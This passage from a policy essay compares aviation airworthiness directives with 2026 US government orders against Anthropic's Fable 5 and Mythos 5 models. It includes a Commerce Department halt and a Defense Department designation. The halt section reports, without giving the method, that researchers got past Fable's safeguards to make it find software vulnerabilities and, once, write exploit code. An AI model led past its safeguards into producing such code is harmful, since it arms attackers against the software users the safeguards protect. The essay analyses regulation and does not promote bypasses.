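| Defined fix | The developer; also any firm outside the tested conditions | The tests in the annex, including all failures | The halting authority, with appeal to a court |

To tell whether real incidents have become rarer, the authority will also need figures from before the fix. The FAA lacked these for 5G. By early 2023 it had more than 420 reports of altimeter anomalies near 5G towers. It closed those that had another explanation or too little data, but it couldn't rule out 5G in the rest, about 100 by the commenters' count. Airbus and CTIA, a trade group for the wireless industry, asked how many anomalies had happened in similar places before 5G, but the FAA hadn't collected comparable data. An authority that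 halts a model should get the developer's incident records at the start, while they still exist.

Since an order may change within days, each replacement order should list the earlier approvals and state which ones survive. Under the FAA's default, unlisted approvals lapse. This is right when the danger has grown, but it means a clerical omission could cut off a hospital overnight. Keeping unlisted approvals valid for perhaps 14 days, unless the new order expressly cancels them, would prevent this.

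### How exceptions go wrong

An authority can receive more requests than it can handle. Suppose the makers of 400 of the 1,000 products ask to keep using the halted model, and the authority can review 20 requests a week. The last applicant waits 20 weeks, by which time most of the others could have switched models. If 15 standard safeguards would cover 360 of the products, the authority needs to do only 55 reviews, 15 for the safeguards and 40 for the unusual products, and finishes in under three weeks. The altimeter approvals worked much the same way. By January 2023, when the FAA proposed replacing the first directive in a document also titled *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes*, it had reviewed data from dozens of AMOC requests, a small number for a fleet of thousands.

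Some applicants may get better treatment than others. In 2023, the International Air Transport Association complained that altimeter manufacturers were serving the US fleet first and that the FAA had left foreign carriers out of its discussions. The FAA replied that the association had attended some of the meetings and that supply was a business matter outside the agency's authority. In 2026, Lufthansa asked the FAA to forbid discrimination in deliveries, and regional airlines asked for protection against losing their place to larger ones. The FAA gave a similar answer. Winners of the FCC's auction will also fund rebates for US aircraft owners but not for foreign operators.

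An AI developer could also give the fixed model to its largest customers first, though it would have less excuse, because software doesn't run short as altimeters do. The order could require the developer to offer the fix to every customer on the same day. Favoritism is harder to prevent when officials choose who may keep using a model, as with the trusted-partner list of June 2026. If officials published their criteria and reasons, a rejected hospital could at least compare its case with those of the hospitals that got permission.

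Temporary arrangements also tend to last. The FAA called its altimeter directive an interim action in 2021 and used the same label in 2023 and 2026. The final deadline for better altimeters is almost 13 years after the first directive. Some of this delay was reasonable, because engineers had to agree on a standard for the new altimeters and the FCC kept changing the frequencies. But the FAA assumed that, without a new requirement, the phone companies would have to extend their voluntary limits indefinitely and the restrictions on airplanes would stay.

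The FAA also had no definitive data on how many airplanes had received the upgrade since 2023, so in its 2026 directive on Canadian airspace it reused its 2023 estimate that almost 7,000 of about 8,000 US airplanes had tolerant altimeters.

Exceptions to an AI halt should expire automatically, but the order itself should not. If the order expired because officials missed a deadline, a dangerous model could return without anyone deciding that it was safe. The developer also needs protection against a halt that continues through neglect, so the authority should have to rule on a proposed fix within a set time, and the developer should be able to go to court if it doesn't. A hospital that wants its exception extended by 30 days should have to report which replacements it has tested and what still prevents it from switching. If it gives the same answer three times, the authority should find out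 whether no substitute exists or the hospital has stopped looking.

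## Two United States orders against Anthropic's models in 2026, checked step by step

In March 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude in military work. In June the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign national could use two new Claude models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The June order is the closest any action against a foundation model has come to an emergency airworthiness directive.

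### The Commerce Department's halt, June 12 to July 1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

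At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and faced civil and criminal penalties if it didn't comply. The quotation is from Newstimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

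Lutnick's letter didn't bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic suspended access for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. That evening, the programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a one-word message about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

On June 26, Lutnick wrote again, allowing organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos without a license. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, the department withdrew all the June 12 controls. Anthropic restored Fable to its own services on July 1, and GitHub re-enabled it the same day.

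### How dangerous was the bypass?

Lutnick's letter didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, but an administration official gave some reasons anonymously in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official said that another company had reported getting past the safeguards, and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. According to the official, the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps for a few weeks.

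The other company was Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The administration later said Anthropic hadn't responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

The best argument for the order is that Fable's safeguards were the main thing keeping Mythos's abilities from the public. Fable is the same model as Mythos, which Anthropic itself says finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. An official who learns on the third day that someone has got past the safeguards can't immediately know how much else the method unlocks. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the order's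 legal theory novel but accepts that the risk finding had a factual basis in the public record.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and that no model can resist every such attempt. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that if the government halted models over narrow bypasses, no leading developer could release anything new.

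Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

This is a serious objection, because removing Fable would deny an attacker very little if weaker models could produce the same results. But it doesn't fully settle the matter. The tests showed that the reported results were ordinary, but the method had still gotten past Fable's safeguards, and the government also had to worry about what the same method might produce next.

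Anthropic answered that the method worked only on requests it had blocked as a precaution, and gave access to none of the abilities unique to Mythos. It also said that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the department may have overreacted. But this account of the government's testing comes from Anthropic, whose description of the bypass also changed. On June 12 it mentioned only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and it didn't mention the exploit code until June 30.

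More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives asked the administration to lift the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Josh Kamdjou, the founder of an email security company, said that finding a vulnerability is very different from using it in an attack, but that restrictions might make sense later for more capable models.

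Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, put twelve questions to the department in a June 18 letter (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other available models could do the same things, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and what would have to happen for it to lift the order.

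Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". No other department had reviewed the order first, because this kind of letter doesn't require such a review.

### Is access to a model an export?

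The June 12 order was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for something. The department has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a national security law site.

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence user.

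Lawyers doubted that either provision covered this, mainly because it wasn't clear that Anthropic had exported anything. When someone in Brazil asks Fable a question, the model's parameters stay on the server and only the answer goes to Brazil. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely isn't an export if nobody transfers the technology or source code. Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress that would give the department power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

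The department could reply that access lets a foreign company copy a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The regulations don't treat showing a foreign national a compiled program as an export, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Another problem was that the order was broader than the military-intelligence rule, which applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia. The order applied equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Russian intelligence officer. The House members also asked whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public-notice process for identifying emerging technologies.

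### What stopped during the halt

Many companies that resold Fable removed it within hours. GitHub (2026) suspended it in every version of Copilot, its coding assistant, but kept the other Claude models. Amazon's cloud service revoked access to Fable and Mythos for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Vercel, whose gateway connects software to many companies' models, suspended Fable and told customers it didn't know "if or when" access would return.

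Netlify, which runs a similar gateway, reported that requests for Fable were failing. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), a record of that notice, lists the incident as resolved after two days, although Anthropic didn't restore the model for another two weeks. An estimate of the disruption's length based on such records would be much too short.

The effect on a product depended on how its maker had connected it to the model. Willison's script received an error message recommending Opus 4.8, an older Claude model, so a program that requested Fable by name would fail unless it had a working fallback. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* describes a suspension in which direct requests returned an error and automatic routing skipped Fable. But the notice attributes the suspension to a "usage-policy matter" with Anthropic, so it may concern a separate event.

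There is no public count of the products that stopped working, but the number was probably small. Fable was three days old, GitHub was still rolling it out, and GitHub's business customers had to turn it on themselves. Most firms could go back to the model they had used the week before, so nearly all the affected products would belong with the 600 in the earlier example that switch at once. A halt of Opus 4.8, which many more products presumably relied on, would have been a far better test of a cascade.

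In the clearest measurement, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) found that Anthropic's share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% two weeks later. Anthropic's traffic fell about 5%, from 5.95 trillion to 5.63 trillion tokens a week, while total traffic on OpenRouter grew.

The article concludes that GLM, a Chinese family of models, took most of the lost share. That is possible, but a new GLM model came out four days after the halt began and would have attracted users anyway. The article also puts GLM's share before the halt at zero, while its daily figures imply nearly 2%. Anthropic's traffic was still roughly a fifth higher than in the week before Fable came out, so most of the traffic it lost seems to have come from the extra interest in a new model.

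Mythos users had more to lose because they had no equal substitute. Anthropic had opened the model to more than 150 organizations earlier that month, and many were using it to find weaknesses in software before attackers could. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that the order would shorten the time they had to prepare. That harm is plausible, but nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unfixed because of the order.

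### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington, DC, on June 23. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its legal authority and that the company had a contractual right to use Fable.

Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" in its filing, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The company said Fable was at the center of its development work and that it could never recover the ground it lost to competitors while it was without the model. Legion was arguing its own case, Fable had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic's older models were still available. Legion may well have lost useful work, but "existential" is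 hard to accept without figures.

The company dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so the judge never ruled on whether the order was lawful. A short halt is difficult to challenge because the government may withdraw the order before a customer can find a lawyer and file a case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said every company building on American AI still faced the same threat.

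### Predictions about the longer-term effects

Commentators made larger claims while the models were off. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model and that foreign customers might turn to models built in their own countries. OpenAI did first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, but it did so at the government's request, which is not quite the same as hesitating.

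The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated Anthropic's value shortly after a stock market listing. It lowered its pessimistic estimate to about $627 billion, then raised it to around $720 billion once the government lifted the order. Its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These figures come from a forecasting model and don't measure any loss.

In October, Anthropic was still warning investors in its prospectus that government actions could lead to lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies routinely include such warnings, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out, so they are weak evidence of actual harm.

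### The Defense Department's supply-chain-risk designation

The Defense Department wanted its contract with Anthropic to allow the use of Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The department had up to six months to phase Claude out. It confirmed the designation in writing in early March.

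The department relied on two procurement laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code allows it to exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems to reduce the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. An official must also find that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. Section 4713 of title 41 gives federal agencies a similar power over purchases of information technology.

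Hegseth at first said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic read the formal letter as much narrower. Under that reading, an aerospace company couldn't use Claude in its work on a defense contract but could still use it to write advertisements for its civilian products.

Officials argued that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful missions the armed forces may carry out, and that a supplier that objected to a mission might interfere with its product at a critical moment. Anthropic said the government was punishing it for a policy disagreement. Both sides had a point. Like any customer, the military is free to choose a supplier whose terms it prefers. But it could have ended its contract without calling Anthropic a security risk, and that designation also affected other companies' choice of tools.

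Anthropic sued on March 9 in a federal district court in California and in the appeals court in Washington, DC. The California complaint, as copied on the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026), lists the Treasury, the State Department and the Federal Housing Finance Agency among the defendants, so the dispute had already spread beyond the military.

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in California, issued a preliminary order blocking both the designation under the title 10 law and the president's instruction to other agencies. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. But on April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. In late June the Defense Department was still looking for other AI providers, according to Fortune (2026).

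### How the two orders compare with a component directive

| Step | Component directive | Commerce order | Defense designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A part, usually by number | Two named models, when foreign nationals use them | A company |
| Stated danger | A defect, described in the published rule | None in the letter | Possible subversion of military systems |
| Tracing | Operators search their aircraft and records | Developer and cloud companies cut off access | Contractors look for Claude in their defense work |
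| Deadline | Set by the risk, the work and the supply of parts | Immediate | Up to six months for the department |
| Estimate of effects | Labor and parts for US aircraft | None announced | None announced |
| Exceptions | Special flight permits and alternative methods of compliance | Individual licenses, then a list of approved users | Reportedly, critical work with no alternative |
| Conditions for lifting | A defined fix for each aircraft | None stated in advance | No technical fix |

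The Commerce Department named the models, but it isn't clear that it chose the right target. By the FAA's part-or-installation test, the bypass looks like an installation problem, because the fault was in Fable's safeguards. The bypass gave Mythos users little they didn't already have, since their version had fewer safeguards. An order to fix the bypass could have covered only Fable with its original safeguards, much as the V2500 directive covered only engines that contained certain blades.

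If the danger was the underlying model's skill at hacking, it made sense to name both Fable and Mythos, but then new safeguards on Fable were no reason to release Mythos as well. Neither explanation accounts for restricting only foreign nationals, since an American criminal could have used the bypass just as easily. That limit came from the law the department was using, which regulates exports. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so the partial restriction became a complete one.

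The FAA would also have had to describe the unsafe condition. It can delay a public explanation, as it did with the oxygen generators in 2011, but the airlines in that case knew exactly what to disable. When Anthropic switched off its models, it had received only verbal evidence from the government and was relying on a report it believed had prompted the order. The department had a good reason not to publish a working bypass, but it is harder to see why it couldn't give the details in writing to Anthropic, which had to fix the problem.

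A directive also depends on a finding about other products of the same design. After the MD-11 crash, the FAA compared related airplanes and extended its order to them within six days. The tests of GPT-5.5, Kimi and the others warranted a similar comparison in June. The department should have restricted those models too if they were equally dangerous, or otherwise explained what made Fable different. Kessler said the government makes its own assessments of leading models. The department could have answered much of the criticism by publishing a summary of those assessments.

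Tracing was the easiest step, because Anthropic and a few cloud companies controlled access to Fable. It was harder under the Defense Department's order, because each contractor had to find Claude in its own work, which is closer to what an airline does after a component directive. That search may be difficult for a contractor that, like the hospital in the earlier example, reaches Claude through another firm's software.

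An immediate deadline was reasonable if the department feared deliberate misuse, because 20 days' public notice would have helped attackers. That fear doesn't explain why trusted Mythos users had to stop on the same evening. They were using the model to repair software, and the government eventually approved some of them. A grace period for vetted organizations would have let much of that work continue, though Anthropic would still have had to keep the model from their foreign employees.

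The department allowed exceptions through licenses, which Anthropic could apply for in the export bureau's online system, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. That procedure suits a company selling a machine to one foreign buyer, but would have been almost useless for a service with millions of users. The letter, as reported, also included no equivalent of a special flight permit to let users finish a task or save their work. The list of June 26 was more practical, but Lutnick could remove an organization from it without giving a reason. An airline with an approved alternative method of compliance has better protection because its approval rests on evidence of safety.

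Lutnick set no test for lifting the controls, which were to last "until further notice". Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier resembles the fix defined in an airworthiness directive, except that nobody had announced in advance that it would be enough. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models, share information about bypasses and provide computing power for joint research. Lutnick's June 26 letter mentioned commitments of this kind, so the controls were probably not lifted because of the classifier alone.

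The new classifier used in the fix blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A firm whose product worked well with Fable on June 11 therefore had reason to test it again in July.

The Commerce order had one clear advantage over a directive, which was that Lutnick could end it with another letter. Ending a directive takes a new rule, and the FAA's 5G restrictions are still in force after almost five years. A faulty order is less harmful if officials can withdraw it in a day, although they can also reimpose it just as easily.

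A new classifier or a better test result wouldn't have satisfied the Defense Department, because no defect had caused the designation. To get the designation lifted, Anthropic had to accept the department's terms, persuade it to change its mind or win in court.
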